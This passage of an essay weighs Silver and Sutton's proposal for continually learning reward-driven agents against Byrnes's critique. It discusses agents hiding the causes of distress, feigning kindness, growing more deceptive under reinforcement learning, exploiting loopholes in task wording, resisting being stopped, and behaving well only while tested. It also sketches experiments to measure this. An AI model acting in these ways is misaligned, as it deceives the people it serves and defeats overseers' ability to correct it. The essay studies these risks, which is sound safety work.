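Silver and Sutton concede that their approach increases some risks. Agents that act for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that move away from human data and ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But Silver and Sutton also think an agent that keeps learning has advantages over one that has stopped. It can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change it. They compare the gradual correction of bad rewards to the way people revise the goals they set each other.

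Byrnes has the stronger argument about noticing distress, because an agent that detects distress may respond by hiding its cause. Silver and Sutton don't specify a reward that would prevent this. Byrnes also thinks that, without new techniques, a powerful agent like this would almost certainly only pretend to be kind, but this is harder to establish. He supports his claim that every available reward is dangerous with examples rather than a proof. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since human brains learn from reward too and some very capable people are kind.

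A developer could combine learning from human text with learning from reward by starting with a pretrained model, as Oak Lab is willing to do. It is unclear how much of the model's decency would remain after a long period of learning from reward. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that models trained with more reinforcement learning were already behaving slightly more callously and deceptively.

### Goals and oversight

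Silver and Sutton's agents would still pursue rewards that people had chosen or shaped. Byrnes's argument therefore describes how an agent with an externally set goal could be dangerous, and is not a defence of such goals.

Present systems already follow the wording of a task while missing its point. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT models to settle 200 conjectures, each from a different, randomly chosen paper. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Some of the counterexamples appeared to exploit a condition that the conjecture's author had left out. This is like refuting a claim about all primes by pointing out that it fails for 2, when the author obviously meant odd primes. Doing this is harmless in mathematics and may even help the author, but an agent that treated a company's instructions the same way could do real damage.

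Letting a system choose its own goals removes the fixed target, but the system's unpredictability makes oversight harder. That unpredictability is part of what advocates of open-ended search want, since by Hughes and colleagues' definition an open-ended system's output must be novel as well as learnable. Even learnable output may take people months to understand if a fast system produces it in an hour.

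*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control. Those risks depend on what a system can do as well as on who chose its goal. A program that invents its own theorems inside an isolated computer is probably less dangerous than one that follows a fixed instruction to raise profits and can spend money and write to customers. People's ability to limit, inspect and stop a system seems more important for safety than choosing each of its goals. However, a system whose goals lead it to resist being stopped would undermine those controls, so its goals still matter.

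### Tests of discovery and safety

To find out whether outside goals limit discovery, researchers could start with several copies of one pretrained model. Some would train only on problems chosen by people, and others would also choose what to study, with the same total compute. The copies and human researchers would then each propose questions and definitions in several fields. Experts who didn't know the source of each proposal would choose which to pursue. After a few years, the organisers would count how many had led to results that other researchers used. If the copies trained only on problems chosen by people did as well as the others, outside goals would not be much of a limit. The test would be slow, but scoring the proposals sooner would bring back the problem of deciding in advance what counts as a good idea.

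Researchers could test Byrnes's argument by putting agents in a simulated town and rewarding them for measurable results, such as the residents' health. Some agents would learn only from reward, and others would start with pretraining on human text. Researchers would give both kinds chances to earn more reward by deceiving residents or avoiding correction, and repeat the test with increasingly capable agents. Correction becoming less effective as the agents planned better would support Byrnes. If it worked equally well at every level of capability, Silver and Sutton's confidence in gradual correction would look more reasonable. However, an agent that recognised the test might behave well only until it was over.

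Byrnes also suggests that, as an easier first step, Silver and Sutton write out their proposed reward function in enough detail for others to criticise. Anyone could then look for a plan that would score highly and harm people. If someone found one, the proposal would need to change before anybody built a powerful agent around it.
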